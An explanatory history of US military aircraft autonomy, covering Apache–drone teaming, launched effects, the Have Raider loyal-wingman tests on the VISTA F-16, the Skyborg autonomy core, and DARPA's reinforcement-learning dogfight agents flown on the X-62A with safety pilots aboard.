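Pilots who spoke to Task & Purpose questioned whether Ukraine was the right model. One, with three combat deployments, said the Army's strength was manoeuvre: "We're not a scrappy underdog trying to fight off somebody on our border." Another estimated that 70 percent of a pilot's work was coordination, and asked how a drone would find passengers who had moved from the agreed pick-up point. The second pilot's point is a good argument for crewed transport helicopters but a weaker one for the Apache.

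The Apache's defenders have also found a new use for it, shooting down drones. Crews did this in test firings of 30 mm shells that burst near the target, according to Fletcher (2026), in *Apache helicopters downed drones in air-to-air combat with 30mm proximity ammo*. Łysoń (2026), in *Śmigłowiec Apache dostał nową robotę*, described Apaches hunting drones with help from a scout on the ground in Operation Skyfall II, but noted how large, complex and expensive the helicopter is for such work. Drones also threaten the Apache. In June 2026 an Iranian drone brought one down, and its crew were rescued, according to Noury (2026), in *'They got very lucky,' Trump says of downed Apache helicopter's crew*.

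### The January 2026 test

The Army was still working on pairing the Apache with the Gray Eagle in 2026. In January it spent two weeks testing whether two versions of the Apache, a Black Hawk, a Gray Eagle and its ground control station could work together. The U.S. Army's *Center meets interoperability milestone across Army aviation platforms* (2026) called it the first such test on this scale. Previously, aircraft had two chances a year to be certified, in sessions lasting more than eight weeks.

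The testers filed two fault reports, one major and one minor. As of March, a review board had not yet ruled on how serious the faults were, and the Army did not describe either one. The Apache and Gray Eagle first flew together in 2011, so a major fault 15 years later suggests that keeping their software compatible takes continuing work.

### Launched effects

The Army's main candidate to replace the drone teamed with its helicopters is a family of small drones it calls launched effects. Soldiers can launch them from the ground or from larger aircraft in flight. Depending on the type, they find targets, jam radars or radios, act as decoys, or attack. They are meant to enter defended airspace ahead of the helicopter.

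The Army had planned for the scout helicopter to be the first aircraft to carry launched effects. After cancelling it, the Army gave priority to ground launch, which it could introduce sooner, and shifted its work on air launch mainly to the Black Hawk. In April 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered launched effects for every division by the end of 2026, about four years earlier than planned. Army officials told GAO that they planned to field the first air-launched versions in July 2026.

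A Black Hawk launched an Anduril Altius-700 drone in an Army exercise. Cenciotti (2026), in *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700*, reported that the crew used the drone to find a target autonomously, pass the data to other aircraft and strike.

These drones change the crew's work, which until now has mostly involved one drone at a time. Grant Taylor, an Army research psychologist, told Army Times in 2017 that connecting to a drone was so slow and difficult that crews tended to stay with the first one they reached. His colleagues had simulated software that let one operator direct several drones, an idea that later simulator studies have examined in detail. They did not expect to field it until about 2035 to 2040, so divisions may receive launched effects well before a helicopter crew can comfortably manage a group of them.

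A crew with several drones in the air has to give them tasks instead of steering them. Ryan described the difference using another family of small drones, which a soldier can fly by hand, give waypoints, or tell to search a box on the map and report what they find. In the last case, the soldier chooses the area and the job, while software sets the flight path and points the sensors. The crew then has to judge the reports as they come in and decide which drone to send where.

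Unlike a Gray Eagle, a drone launched from a helicopter may have no ground crew, which leaves the helicopter's crew with more to check. Retired Lt. Gen. Anthony Crutchfield, a former head of the aviation centre, wanted drones that protect helicopters to work automatically because "we should not add an extra burden on to that flight crew." If the drone is itself the weapon, the crew also loses a chance to stop the attack, because sending the drone into the target and firing are the same decision.

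## Have Raider and the F-16 as a stand-in for a drone, 2015 to 2017

An Apache crew that wanted to move a Gray Eagle had to take over its controls. The Air Force wanted a drone that a fighter pilot could give a task and then leave alone. In 2015 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) started the Loyal Wingman project to develop the software for this. Two rounds of test flights called Have Raider, in 2015 and 2017, tried out Lockheed Martin's software in a modified F-16.

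### What the laboratory wanted

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomy for Loyal Wingman Testbed* (2016), a request to companies for suitable test aircraft, defined a loyal wingman as a drone that joins piloted fighters in a strike. The crewed lead would have tactical command of the drone but would not have to direct it full-time, and the drone would not depend on a ground station. A Gray Eagle needed its ground crew even when an Apache crew was steering it, so the loyal wingman's software would have to do much of the ground crew's work.

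Later that month, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work suggested pairing an unmanned F-16 with the newer F-35, according to Dillow's *The Pentagon Wants Autonomous Fighter Jets to Join the F-35 in Combat* (2016). The Air Force already used retired F-16s as target drones, but people on the ground steered them. Work also promised that "we will not delegate lethal authority". Kris Kearns, who led AFRL's work on autonomy, told FlightGlobal in 2017 that a pilot would always be involved in identifying targets and using deadly force, although software could help with both. Under this plan, software would also do most of the flying.

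Morley Stone, AFRL's chief technology officer, thought the real test of such software was how it handled events nobody had planned for, which he saw as the biggest gap in the technology.

### The aircraft and its pilots

The modified F-16 was the Variable-stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft (VISTA), a two-seat jet whose computers could make it handle like a different aircraft. It first flew in 1992. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California used it to teach students how other aircraft behave, including ones that are dangerous to fly. Calspan, an aviation research company, operated it for the school.

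AFRL had once operated VISTA itself. Weingarten (2004) reports in *Flight and Aerospace Research* that the laboratory decided in 1999 to stop operating test aircraft and tried to hand VISTA's operations over to its contractor. The contractor could not get liability insurance for a test F-16, so the jet went to the school in October 2000.

The aircraft's design suits it to testing unproven software. According to Calspan's customer brochure, *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), the person flying the simulation sits in front, and the pilot in command sits behind with separate controls. This safety pilot and an automatic monitor keep the jet within its limits. Because the jet's safety doesn't depend on the simulation computers, engineers can change the software on those computers without extensive checks. In Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*, Col. James Valpiani, a later commandant of the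 school, said the aircraft could test "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly" without real risk to the jet or its crew. The school has since used the aircraft, renamed the X-62A, to test machine-learned pilots.

The F-16, known as VISTA, had pilots aboard as a precaution in both rounds of tests, as The War Zone reported in 2021 when the Air Force renamed the aircraft. The jet's layout supports this, since the pilot in command works from the rear seat. Calspan also stated in 2022 that a safety pilot is always aboard during tests of the simulation system, ready to disengage it. Several outlets had nevertheless reported that the jet flew with nobody aboard. The National Interest's *U.S. Air Force Sends Robotic F-16s Into Mock Combat* (2017) described a "pilotless F-16", and Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote of "the unmanned F-16". Both relied on a press release in which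 Lockheed Martin (2017) called the jet a "surrogate Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle" and didn't mention the people in it.

Public accounts of Have Raider do not explain when the safety pilot would have taken over. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for a proposed test on VISTA or a Learjet, gives some idea of the usual precautions. In that test, software would bring a wingman back into formation. Testers would first try every scenario in simulation. In flight, the wingman's safety pilot would take control if another aircraft came close, and the pilots of both jets would end the test if conditions went beyond those foreseen.

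### Have Raider I

In 2015 VISTA flew with another F-16 as its lead. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own*, the aim was to test whether VISTA could detect the lead, join up with it and hold formation as a human wingman would. VISTA flew in formation, broke off to follow a set route and carry out a practice ground attack, and then rejoined the lead.

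Before Have Raider, an autonomous T-33 had already held formation with a manoeuvring, piloted F-15 in an experiment described in *UAV as a Reliable Wingman*. When the experimenters cut the fast data link between the jets, the T-33 moved farther away for safety and followed a procedure for finding the F-15 again. Have Raider I added a trip to a target and back, and several ways for the lead pilot to give orders.

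The lead pilot could control VISTA directly through the F-16's own cockpit controls or pick a mission that people had planned beforehand. If the pilot picked a mission, VISTA flew it, assessed the damage and rejoined the lead aircraft. Shawn Whitcomb, who managed Lockheed's Loyal Wingman work, described both options to Warwick in *Lockheed's Skunk Works Demos Autonomy For Unmanned Loyal Wingman*, an Aviation Week article that the blog Grams luftfartsblogg reposted.

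The lead pilot could also use a "wing flash", rolling the aircraft 90 degrees and back. Pilots do this during radio silence to tell a wingman to change position. Lockheed programmed VISTA to respond according to the stage of the mission, for example by moving from abreast of the lead to a closer position. Whitcomb did not explain how the software detected the roll. If it relied on data sent from the lead aircraft, the signal would save the pilot a radio call but would not work if the data link failed.

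Controlling a drone directly takes a lot of attention from a pilot who is already flying a fighter. Choosing a prepared mission takes far less, but the route and target are fixed before take-off, and a new missile site on the route could make the plan useless. Lockheed and AFRL worked on that problem in the second round of flights.

### Avoiding collisions in formation

A wingman's collision avoidance system has to keep aircraft apart while still letting the wingman fly close to its lead. Lockheed linked the Have Raider I software to its own automatic collision avoidance systems but published little about how they worked together. FlightGlobal described a system with the same purpose that AFRL was testing on aircraft at Edwards in 2016 and 2017.

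Aircraft carrying that system share their position and speed over a data link. The software predicts where each one will be and can compare up to 19 to find the most dangerous. If it predicts a collision, it carries out one of nine escape manoeuvres. Seven combine a roll and a pull, one pushes the nose down to pass underneath, and the last locks the pilot out of what he was doing until the other aircraft is clear. The system can still avoid an aircraft without the data link if radar can track it.

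To let a wingman rejoin its lead, engineers had to define a zone, based on distance and closing speed, in which the system would go on standby. If the zone was too small, the system would keep forcing the wingman out of formation, and if it was too large, the system might not act when the wingman was about to hit the lead. AFRL was still working on the zone in early 2017, well after Have Raider I.

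Avoiding the ground was simpler, and F-16s in service already had a system for it. The software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. But its designers had assumed that a pilot would then take over. Kearns pointed out that on a drone, software has to keep flying the aircraft after the pull-up without putting it into another dive. The combined system also pulled up too early in some places, because it treated the highest point in the surrounding terrain as the floor for the whole area. This is a nuisance in a piloted jet, but it could spoil a drone's attack because nobody is aboard to resume it.

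Collision avoidance therefore gives software the last word on the flight path for a few seconds, whoever set the path before.

### Have Raider II

The second round took place over two weeks in March 2017. Whitcomb told Warwick that the team wanted to put mission planning on the drone itself instead of keeping it on a ground station. Students at the Test Pilot School flew the tests as their final project. VISTA stood in for the drone with pilots aboard, but this time the lead aircraft was simulated on the ground and sent VISTA orders over a data link.

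Engineers installed the planning software on an extra computer. A gateway connected that computer to VISTA's flight control computer, which used the formation and route-following functions from Have Raider I. This arrangement was an early form of the split between mission autonomy and flight autonomy.

The team connected the parts using Open Mission Systems (OMS), an Air Force standard for the interfaces between aircraft software and equipment. Without a common standard, engineers may have to write new connections whenever they add a component from another company. Michael Coy, an AFRL computer engineer, said in Lockheed Martin's release that OMS had made it possible to insert new components rapidly. The company gave no times or costs to support this. VISTA was also unusually easy to modify because its safety pilot and monitor already let engineers change test software quickly.

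The lead sent orders using a related set of standard messages called UCI. Lockheed had begun testing a cockpit interface that would turn a pilot's simple instruction into these messages, and was considering touchscreens and voice recognition for it.

### A sortie step by step

No public account follows one flight from beginning to end. Smithsonian magazine and Warwick together describe the events that made up a test mission, although the testers may have varied their order:

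1. The operator gives VISTA a ground-attack mission and sets the priorities.
2. The software checks what is available, including weapons, and plans the attack with VISTA as one of the participants. It decides which tasks come first.
3. The flight control computer flies the planned route.
4. The simulated lead reports a surface-to-air missile site that was not in the original plan. The site exists only in the simulation.
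5. The software changes the route to reduce VISTA's exposure to the missiles while still reaching the target.
6. The testers cut the data link. The software continues the mission as planned and reconnects when the link returns.
7. The testers add more missile sites and targets, or take away a type of weapon, and the software plans again.
8. VISTA completes a simulated attack.

The safety pilot could disengage the test software at any point and fly the jet by hand.

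In Smithsonian's account of the mission, VISTA received the missile site's position from the simulated lead, so the flights tested how the software responded to a threat, not whether VISTA could find one. The article nevertheless opens by describing a drone that can detect threats on its own, and Whitcomb spoke of what happened when the vehicle "saw" a new threat. In combat, a drone might get a late, wrong or incomplete report, and its software would then replan around the wrong location.

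The two rounds divided the five decisions as follows.

| Decision | Have Raider I, prepared mission | Have Raider II |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path | People planned the route, software flew it | Software planned and changed the route |
| Sensors | Not reported | Not reported; the simulated lead supplied the threat |
| Target | People, before the flight | People set the mission and priorities, software ordered the tasks |
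| Weapon release | Simulated; no account of who gave the order | Simulated; no account of who gave the order |
| Abort or take back | Safety pilot aboard | Safety pilot aboard |

The National Interest noted that it was unclear who would authorise the drone to fire, and presumed that the lead pilot would. But Have Raider II also tested what the jet did when it lost contact at a critical point, when a drone could not ask its lead for permission. If a pilot must approve every use of force, either the drone has to hold fire until the link returns or the pilot has to approve the attack beforehand. Advance approval is harder to justify if the software may then replan the attack. The testers did not have to settle this question because the weapons were simulated.

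### How well the software performed

Renee Pasman, who directed mission systems planning at Lockheed, told Smithsonian magazine that VISTA had reacted just as the team hoped. Lockheed did not publish how many missions the jet flew, how many it completed, or how often a safety pilot had to step in. The flights are good evidence that the software could replan in the air and fly the new route, but without those figures it is hard to judge how reliably it could do so.

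A comparison with human pilots may have been the most informative part of the tests. Some of the students, all experienced pilots, flew the same missions without knowing which threats would appear or how the software had dealt with them. The results were still under evaluation at the time of the Smithsonian article. Whitcomb said the computer could follow the rules for a particular mission "perfectly". That is useful in a wingman, but a pilot may do better by departing from the plan when its assumptions turn out to be wrong, the kind of unplanned event that worried Stone. Only the comparison could show whether the students made better choices, and Lockheed Martin's *Unmanned Military Case Study*, a later summary of Have Raider, leaves it out.

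The case study states that effective teaming reduces a pilot's mental workload but includes no measurements. Have Raider I had a pilot in the lead aircraft who could have reported how demanding each method of control was, but Lockheed released no such findings. Have Raider II could not have measured the workload of a fighter pilot leading a drone, because nobody was flying the lead aircraft. Meanwhile, AFRL was studying how F-35 pilots handled their existing tasks, to work out which ones a wingman could usefully take over.

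Lockheed described Have Raider as a demonstration and expected parts of the software to need years more work before entering service. AFRL planned to move from the F-16 to small drones with a length or span of about 2.4 metres, and then to larger ones. Inside Defense reported plans for 16 flight tests with crewed and uncrewed aircraft, starting in late 2018. AFRL scheduled a full strike mission against defended targets for the 2022 fiscal year, but by then the Air Force was putting its wingman software into jet drones under another project, Skyborg.

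## Skyborg and software that moves between aircraft, 2018 to 2023

Lockheed's Have Raider software flew on one modified F-16 with pilots aboard. In October 2018 AFRL started Skyborg to develop both drones cheap enough to lose in combat and a single set of control software that could fly many types of drone. Skyborg's software later flew three types. On the flights that the Air Force described in detail, it mostly followed navigation commands and kept the drones inside set boundaries.

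AFRL's *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative* describes the project's first approach to companies, in March 2019. Ben Tran, the project manager, had instructions to field an early prototype by the end of 2023. Later in 2019 the Air Force made Skyborg one of its first three Vanguards, projects it wanted to move quickly from the laboratory into service. AFRL therefore shared control with the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), which buys Air Force aircraft. Brig. Gen. Dale White ran the center's fighter programmes and became Skyborg's main spokesman.

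Breaking Defense's *Budgetary Pressures Could Push Skyborg Beyond 2023* (2021) divides Skyborg into a low-cost drone, the software that would fly it, and a series of test flights. AFRL named the software the autonomy core system and the flights the Autonomous Attritable Aircraft Experiment.

### Drones a commander could afford to lose

According to Janes, the Air Force's term "attritable" meant that a drone was cheap enough for a commander to risk losing, but not expendable. The Air Force had a price of $2 million to $20 million in mind, according to FlightGlobal, when an F-35A cost about $80 million. Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Air Force awards 4 contracts to facilitate hybrid manned-unmanned missions* defines "attritable" as a design trait that trades away reliability and maintenance for a low price.

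Senior officers wanted these drones partly as targets. DefenseScoop's *Air Force positions autonomous drones, networked weapon systems as top priorities* reported in 2022 that Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, hoped Chinese air defences would use up their missiles on them. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall suggested that a commander might deliberately sacrifice a drone for "a major operational advantage".

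The idea only works if the drones stay cheap, and Wilsbach warned against making them so expensive that nobody would want to risk them. Kendall's price limit was loose. He wanted the drones to cost no more than half as much as the crewed aircraft they would accompany, including the B-21 bomber, for which the Air Force had set a target of $550 million each in 2010 dollars. A drone accompanying the B-21 could therefore cost $275 million, almost 14 times the top of Skyborg's price range.

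Losing a cheap drone can also ground others. Kratos stopped flying its XQ-58 Valkyrie, one of the types Skyborg used, while it investigated a crash in Utah on a company-funded flight, according to Air Data News' *Kratos pauses XQ-58 Valkyrie flights after drone crashes during Utah test*. An air force at war might accept the loss and keep flying, but it would still need to know whether the rest of the fleet had the same fault.

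### The autonomy core

AFRL wanted the drone to take off and land by itself, fly in bad weather, and avoid terrain and other aircraft, according to DSIAC's *Meet the Future Unmanned Force*. Matt Duquette, an AFRL engineer, called Skyborg "a vessel for AI technologies". Simple algorithms would fly the aircraft first, and developers would later add more complex ones for parts of the mission.

In May 2020 AFRL gave the defence company Leidos a $28.6 million contract to design the core. Trimble reported in *AFRL Taps Leidos To Adapt Sea Hunter Autonomy For Skyborg* that the company would start from the software of Sea Hunter, an uncrewed Navy ship. AFRL called the resulting software suite ODIN and declined to explain the acronym.

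The government would own the code and load it into the mission computer of any suitable drone. The core would consist of modules, so that a company could supply a new function without rewriting the rest. In a later press briefing on the successor programme (U.S. Air Force, *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, 2022), Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe, who planned future aircraft for the Air Force's combat command, compared the approach to adding an app to a phone. If the basic flight controls are separate from the mission software, engineers can add a skill without testing all the flight controls again.

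The Air Force published much less about how the modules connected. AFLCMC said it would combine cheap drones with "open missions systems", which suggests the same family of interface standards that Have Raider used. Inside Defense reported that the project's statement of objectives was "for official use only".

AFRL gave more detail about what the core would eventually do in combat. It would detect threats in the air and on the ground, assess how close and dangerous they were, and identify ways to attack or avoid them. A fact sheet from AFRL (2021) describes the core as making decisions under rules of engagement set by its crewed teammates, but also as supplying pilots with data for their own decisions. In the first role, the software chooses within limits the pilot has set beforehand, while in the second the pilot makes each choice.

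Aviation Week's *Skyborg's Time Approaching, U.S. Air Force Says* suggests that how much a Skyborg drone decides for itself would vary with the mission. If an MQ-9 Reaper's sensors find a missile launcher, a person on the ground decides whether to attack it or steer away. A Skyborg drone might make that decision itself or refer it to a person, depending on the rules of engagement. If it lost contact, it would choose from a set of responses that fitted the commander's objectives.

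Software with that much freedom is hard to test in advance, and Duquette described two ways to make it safe. Engineers can prove mathematically, during design, that the software will always behave in certain ways, or they can have the aircraft check the software's behaviour as it runs. Duquette thought run-time checking was more practical. It lets engineers put unproven software on the same aircraft as the functions that keep it flying.

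### The flights

In December 2020 the Air Force ordered prototypes from Kratos for $37.8 million, Boeing for $25.7 million and General Atomics for $14.3 million. That month an XQ-58A flew near an F-22 and an F-35, carrying equipment to translate between the two fighters' incompatible data links. In March 2021 an XQ-58A released a payload from its internal weapons bay for the first time. Neither flight tested Skyborg's autonomy core, which did not fly on any aircraft until the end of April 2021, though accounts of Skyborg often include the December flight.

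The core first flew at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida on a UTAP-22 Mako, a jet that Kratos had developed from an aerial target. Scott (2021) counted three Mako flights between 29 April and 5 May. AFRL called the initial flight the first demonstration of "active autonomy" on an Air Force test range, but the earlier Have Raider tests contradict this unless AFRL meant only uncrewed aircraft.

The next two tests took place at Orange Flag, an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California where many aircraft try out new equipment together.

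| Date | Aircraft | Length | What the core did | Monitored from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2021 | One UTAP-22 Mako | 2 h 10 min | Followed navigation commands within geofences and flight limits | Air and ground |
| 24 June 2021 | One MQ-20 Avenger | 2 h 30 min | The same tasks, with the same software release | Ground |
| 26 October 2021 | Two MQ-20 Avengers | Several hours | Also exchanged messages between the drones to coordinate their flight | Ground |

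An Orange Flag organiser said the June flight was the first known test of an autonomous drone in an exercise of this size (Del Aguila, 2021, *Test Flag Enterprise integrates autonomy into Orange Flag*). The exercise covered ranges in California and Florida, so the drone could take part without flying close to crewed aircraft.

### The June 2021 flight step by step

The Avenger is a much larger aircraft than the Mako, in the heaviest of the US military's five drone classes. AFLCMC's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event* (2021) and Air Force Times' *Skyborg makes its second flight* (2021) together give this outline, although they do not list the individual commands:

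1. A human operator launches the Avenger and flies it to a safe altitude.
2. The safety pilot, who is on the ground, holds the drone steady and level and then hands control to the core.
3. The core receives navigation commands and turns them into manoeuvres.
4. The core reacts to geofences, boundaries on a digital map that the drone must not cross. If a command would take the drone over one, the software has to put the boundary ahead of the command.
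5. The core also stays within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres that the aircraft can safely fly. This differs from one type of drone to another, so the software needs the right limits for each.
6. People at a ground station watch the core throughout.

The Air Force also listed "coordinated maneuvering", without explaining what a single drone was coordinating with.

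People on the ground chose where the Avenger should go, and the core worked out how to fly there. The Air Force described no sensor tasks, targets or weapons, so the flight tested only the path and the transfer of control. Have Raider had kept a safety pilot aboard, but the Avenger's safety pilot needed a working data link to take over. If the link had failed, the limits in the drone's own software would have been the main protection for other aircraft.

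### An artificial-intelligence wingman, or an autopilot?

These flights fell well short of the wingman that the Air Force had described. Aviation Week judged in August 2021 that the experiments had been "limited to the basics". Four years earlier, Have Raider's software had replanned an attack around new missile sites, and public accounts of Skyborg's 2021 flights describe nothing as demanding. The Air Force planned to add more advanced artificial intelligence later. In November 2022 Jobe told reporters that the requirements for Skyborg's successor called for things that real aircraft could already do, not "'Terminator' Skyborg autonomy".

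The bigger gap was the lack of a crewed aircraft leading the drones. After the first Mako flight, AFRL said that later tests would team crewed aircraft with several drones flown by the core. The Air Force said so again after each of the Orange Flag flights, and in spring 2022 an AFRL spokesperson still described such tests as future work. AFLCMC's *Skyborg Vanguard takes next steps toward Program of Record* (2021) had announced contract options of up to $13.2 million for Kratos and $7 million for General Atomics, partly to show this teaming by the end of September 2022.

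Some of the work may not have been made public. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Wildly Successful’ Skyborg Will Become Program of Record* mentions flight tests whose details the Air Force had not released. Kratos (2022) announced a successful series of Skyborg flights with two production XQ-58As, and White said in November that year that more XQ-58 testing had just finished at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. But no publicly described flight had a fighter pilot directing a drone flown by the Skyborg core. An F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 years later, outside Skyborg. The 2021 flights therefore provide evidence about flight autonomy and coordination between two drones, but almost none about manned-unmanned teaming.

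White answered that moving the core between aircraft had been the most important thing to prove. The 2021 flights had put it on "two completely different vendors, two completely different aircraft", White told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The argument has some merit, because if every new drone needs its own software, the Air Force has to pay for the same work repeatedly and depends on each manufacturer for every change. Flying the same release on a converted target and a much larger jet within two months was a real result, and simple manoeuvres made it easier to compare the two.

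It was also the easiest kind of software to move. Turning, climbing and staying inside a boundary are much the same job on any aircraft once the software has the right flight limits. Finding a target depends on the drone's radar or camera, and attacking it depends on the weapons. Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute, an air power research group, supported Skyborg's rapid testing but argued that developers had to keep adapting and optimising the artificial intelligence for each aircraft. If Lee is right, most of a wingman's software may not be portable. The Air Force didn't publish how many engineers the move to the Avenger had needed, or how long they had been preparing for it before the Mako flew.

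Even the number of aircraft types that flew with the core is uncertain. White said in November 2022 that it had flown on four different platforms, but AFRL's *Autonomous Attritable Aircraft Experiment (AAAx)* (2022) lists only the Mako, the Avenger and the XQ-58. White had expected a 2022 flight on Boeing's Airpower Teaming System, a drone first developed for Australia, which AFRL does not list. White may have been counting individual aircraft, or a type that AFRL left out.

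### How Skyborg ended

The Air Force became less committed to the 2023 goal before the second Orange Flag flight. In mid-August 2021 White said Skyborg would be ready in 2023 to become a programme of record, meaning a formal purchase with its own budget. The same month White told reporters, "I don't know that I would commit to a timeline". White blamed competing demands for money more than the technology, but also wanted further work on the drones and the software. Trimble reported in *U.S. Air Force Looks Beyond 2023 For Skyborg Fielding* that the Air Force had dropped its commitment to field an early version by the end of the 2023 fiscal year, which was the project's original purpose. The Air Force did not order production of a drone wingman until June 2026.

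Skyborg's budget was small for a combat aircraft program. The Air Force requested $58.6 million for it in the 2022 fiscal year, mostly to develop the core further. It then moved the work into a new budget line, Autonomous Collaborative Platforms, and requested nearly $119 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Defense Daily reported that this was $67 million more than Congress had provided the year before, so the new line had started with about $52 million.

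In August 2022 White, who helped to run Skyborg, called it "wildly successful in terms of what we got out of it". He was measuring it by how well it had prepared the Air Force to buy drone wingmen. The claim is reasonable on that measure, since the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme could begin with tested software and people who knew how to fly it. But Skyborg failed to meet its 2019 goal of a usable prototype in 2023.

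Kristen Baldwin, the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science and technology, announced in November 2022 that the Vanguard was closing down. DefenseScoop's *AFRL’s Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration* reported that she planned one last test in 2023 to show the core's different skills and its ability to move between aircraft. AFRL's closing summary, *Skyborg*, states that the project ended successfully and passed into Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The latest flight it describes used two Avengers in October 2021.

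White had promised that the core would be a "direct lift" into the new programme, which would build on it. Maj. Gen. Heather Pringle, AFRL's commander, more modestly called it a starting point and gave equal weight to the test facilities and expertise that came with it. Two companies, RTX Collins and Shield AI, now supply the mission autonomy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft under a later government standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. It is unclear how much of Skyborg's code remains in use, but its approach to ownership has survived. The government still controls the interfaces and can change suppliers.

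The flight experiments continued on the X-62A, the F-16 from Have Raider, where AFRL expected to run ten times as many tests. Software trained by machine learning flew on the X-62A before moving to a drone. On 25 July 2023 it flew an XQ-58A from Eglin for three hours and solved what AFRL (2023) called a tactically relevant "challenge problem". Skyborg was meant to carry this kind of artificial intelligence, but the software came from another AFRL team, Autonomous Air Combat Operations. An F-15E flew in formation with the drone, though AFRL did not report that its crew gave the drone any orders.

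## Machine-learned pilots in F-16s, 2020 to 2026

Have Raider's and Skyborg's software followed human-written rules in flight. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, took another approach for dogfights, or close-range combat between fighters. Its contractors used reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent works out its own manoeuvres through trial and error in a simulator, with a numerical score for the results. Such agents beat an expert pilot in a simulator in August 2020 and flew against a crewed F-16 over California in September 2023. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16.

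Col. Dan Javorsek, who directed operational testing of the F-35, compared hand-written rules with learned agents in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), a set of slides for the civil aviation regulator. He wrote that hand-written rules run quickly and are easy to explain, but they rarely produce a new tactic, and the work of designing and testing them grows steeply with each situation that engineers add. A learned agent can find tactics that nobody wrote down, but it takes a long time to train, and engineers can explain very little of what it does.

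### How an agent learns to dogfight

A detailed account of the training comes from a mostly Lockheed Martin team, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The trials were a contest between eight teams, which DARPA held to reduce the risk of later flights. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around a realistic model of how an F-16 flies. Training repeats these steps 50 times per simulated second:

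1. The agent receives its own aircraft's position, speed, attitude, fuel and control settings, and the opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining "health". The figures are exact, with no sensor error.
2. It sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle.
3. The simulator moves both aircraft and works out any damage.
4. The training software scores the result and stores it.
5. The learning algorithm draws on the stored results to make high-scoring actions more likely. It also gives some credit for variety, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives.

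An aircraft does damage whenever its opponent is inside a cone 2 degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second is (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. An aircraft that drops below 1,000 feet loses. A fight with no winner after 300 seconds is a draw.

An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent into that cone, so it would learn too little from damage alone. The team therefore added other rewards, with advice from fighter pilots. One is about +1 when the agent is directly behind its opponent and pointing at it, and about −1 when the agent is directly in front of the opponent's nose. Another penalises low flying. The penalty is close to zero at 1,500 feet, 2 points at 1,300 feet and almost 4 points at 1,000 feet, so the agent learns to pull up well before it would lose.

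The team trained three neural networks with different rewards. One manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent, and the other two shot from any direction, one taking more risks than the other. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. Training took up to a month for each of the first three and up to a week for the fourth. The agent started against easy scripted opponents, and once it was winning more than it lost, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent.

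Before the final, the team tested its planned entry against three opponents, in 100 fights each. It won 62 to 65 fights against each opponent and lost 15 to 26. The individual networks' performance varied with the opponent and the starting positions, so success against one opponent is limited evidence of how well they would do against another.

### The AlphaDogfight result

Lockheed's agent finished second, losing the final round to an agent from Heron Systems. Lockheed's agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, partly by taking aggressive head-on shots. Heron's agent also won all five of its fights against a human pilot, which Javorsek attributed to better aiming and decisions.

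The contest suited software, partly because the agents always knew exactly where the opponent was, which no pilot does. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training. The rewards for Lockheed's two shooting networks included no penalty for passing too close to the other aircraft. The 5–0 scores are good evidence that an agent with perfect information can fly and aim more precisely than an expert, but much weaker evidence of how it would do with a real radar, or with a pilot's life at stake in the other jet.

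### From the simulator to the X-62A

Very small differences can make an agent fail outside its simulator. Pope and colleagues found that the same network's outputs differed by around a millionth between graphics processors. These differences, repeated 50 times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training, but the differences between a real aircraft and its model are far larger.

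DARPA's flight programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), began in 2019. It had planned to fly small aircraft first, but went straight to the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the Have Raider tests, still also known as VISTA. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), this saved a year or more. A recent upgrade had given the jet an interface that passes flight data to test software and converts the software's commands into instructions for the flight controls.

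In early December 2022, agents from four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory) flew the X-62A over several days. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was aboard. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulator. Engineers then changed the software between flights, and DefenseScoop (2024) reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights up to September 2023. The line count does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the surrounding software.

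### Against a crewed F-16

The X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The testers began with the agent defending, then let it attack, and finally flew the two jets nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which seems likely, they were just over a second from meeting.

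The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently of its software, and Kohler wrote that they never had to during the dogfights. That statement doesn't cover the earlier flights.

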